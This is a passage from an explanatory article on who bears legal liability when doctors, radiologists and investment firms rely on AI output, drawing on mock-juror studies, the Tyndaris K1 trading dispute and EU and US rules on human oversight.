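| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
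|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 survey, following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. Participants thought it more reasonable to give five times the usual dose on the AI's advice than to give the usual dose against it. Tobia and colleagues point out that the AI was wrong whenever the doctor followed it and right whenever the doctor rejected it. On these ratings, a doctor is safer following wrong advice than rejecting right advice.

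The effect was smaller in the later US survey, where the AI's agreement added 0.42 points. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the later survey also used different wording. German doctors were more lenient overall and rated the two doses about equally when the AI had recommended them. They came from four academic hospitals, however, and may have had less legal experience than court-appointed experts.

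All but one of the averages are above the midpoint of 4, so participants generally considered the decisions fairly reasonable. A difference of half a point might not change a verdict, and a real jury would also hear from opposing experts. Tacconelli and colleagues acknowledge that results from one cancer case may not apply to cases with different stakes or more time pressure.

According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), a study in *NEJM AI* asked more than 1,300 members of the public for a verdict, rather than a rating, on cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied whether an AI had found the problem and whether they told participants how often the AI was wrong.

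In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI. This fell to 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too, a difference that could be due to chance, and rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced support for the patient from half to a third.

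The same team then tested whether the order of work matters. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes an experiment in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist also read the scan before seeing the AI's result, and missed the bleed both times. The injury was the same in both versions, but nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty in the first, compared with 53% in the second.

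Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's output may therefore protect doctors from lawsuits, even though clinical tests have not clearly shown that it protects patients from wrong output. It also takes time. Clyde & Co advises doctors who use chatbots to document why they used one, what they typed, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. A busy doctor could spend longer on that record than on checking the answer.

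Fear of a lawsuit can also lead to unnecessary tests. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans on which a radiologist sees nothing, and two of them do show a bleed. If the radiologist dismisses all 100 flags, two bleeds are missed and, judging by the mock jurors, the radiologist would probably lose if either patient sued. Ordering more tests for everyone would catch both bleeds, but 98 patients would have tests they didn't need. Those tests may be good medicine, because a missed bleed can cause permanent brain damage, but the radiologist has a reason to order them even if they do more harm than good, since the harm falls on other people.

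### A trading system without a reviewer

Few disputes about AI had reached the English courts by July 2026, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). One of the earliest was Tyndaris v MMWWVWM, which Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) describes from the legal submissions. Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, traded on signals from K1, a supercomputer meant to predict the markets' mood from news and social media. Its client, the investment company of a businessman named Li, wanted a fund that traded without human intervention, to keep out emotion and bias.

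K1 started trading in December 2017. Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019) reports that it came to manage $2.5 billion, of which $250 million was Li's own money and the rest was borrowed from Citigroup. On 14 February 2018 the account lost about $20 million, which was 0.8% of the total but 8% of Li's own money. The loss was caused by a stop-loss order, which automatically closes a position once losses reach a set level. Share prices recovered within hours.

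The two sides disagreed about who should have set that level. According to Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune*, Li claimed that Tyndaris had told him K1 would set it each day from market conditions. Costa, who had presented the strategy, said he had told Li that people would set it. K1's developer said K1 had never been designed to set stop-losses.

Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. Li's company counterclaimed for its losses of about $22 million, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. The issues included how thoroughly Tyndaris had tested K1 and how much human intervention was appropriate. The High Court was due to hear the case in mid-2020 unless the parties settled, but there seems to be no public report of the outcome.

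If people set the stop-loss, their poor judgement may have caused the loss, rather than K1. If Tyndaris had promised that K1 would set it, the main problem was a false promise. In either case, Tyndaris could not simply have blamed the machine, a defence that Simmons & Simmons doubts a court would accept.

In B2C2 v Quoine, a Singapore case about mistaken trades, the judge considered what the programmer had known when writing the trading program, because the program largely followed fixed rules. That approach would be harder to apply to a system that learned its behaviour from data.

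### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act treats diagnostic AI as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A 2026 package of amendments, the Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and also amended Article 4, on AI literacy.

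Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own, since general warnings have had mixed results in experiments. Article 26 may be more useful to an injured patient, whose lawyer could ask whom the hospital had assigned to check the AI, what training they had received and whether they could overrule it. But Gitau points out that the Act does not settle how the doctor, the hospital and the AI's maker should share responsibility. The EU proposed a separate directive on AI liability and then dropped it.

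Hospital staff may not know these rules exist. In a survey of 109 professionals at one Romanian centre, *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* (2026) found that 24.8% were familiar with the AI Act and 67.9% with the EU's older data-protection law.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The exemption gives makers a commercial reason to present their software as something a clinician will check. If the software is wrong, they can then argue that the clinician should have checked it, even if the clinician had too little time to do so.

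Investment firms generally owe their clients reasonable care and skill, and Simmons & Simmons warns that a firm may be held responsible for an AI system it bought from someone else. By 2019 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority was telling firms that customers should know when a machine is involved in a decision, firms should be able to explain how their systems work, and board members should understand how the firm uses AI. These expectations put much of the responsibility on senior managers, who can decide whether a system needs a human check before it starts trading.

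### Who becomes more careful

The main argument for holding individuals liable is that people take more care when they have to answer for their decisions. Experiments on accountability give this only mixed support. An employer or insurer also usually pays the damages, although losing a case may still hurt a doctor's reputation or bring them before a regulator.

The threat of liability can improve checking only if the reviewer can check better. A pathologist who has no time to recount the cells, and cannot see which ones the AI classified with low confidence, can do little except refuse the work or order more tests. Blaming that pathologist makes them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and gives the hospital and the AI's maker little reason to change anything.

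Hospital liability puts pressure on the organisation that sets the workload, chooses the tool and arranges the training. It could make individual reviewers less careful if they never faced consequences, but a hospital can discipline a pathologist who had the time and training to check and still signed without looking. Its computer logs and records of the pathologist's other cases may also give it better evidence than a court would have years later.

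The juror experiments suggest that individual liability could make automation bias worse. If jurors blame doctors more for rejecting correct output than for following wrong output, a doctor who is unsure has a reason to agree with the AI, even when they correctly suspect that it is wrong. Hospitals can reduce that pressure by measuring the AI's error rate, which would give a jury some idea of how much to trust it, and by letting doctors record their own reading before they see the AI's.
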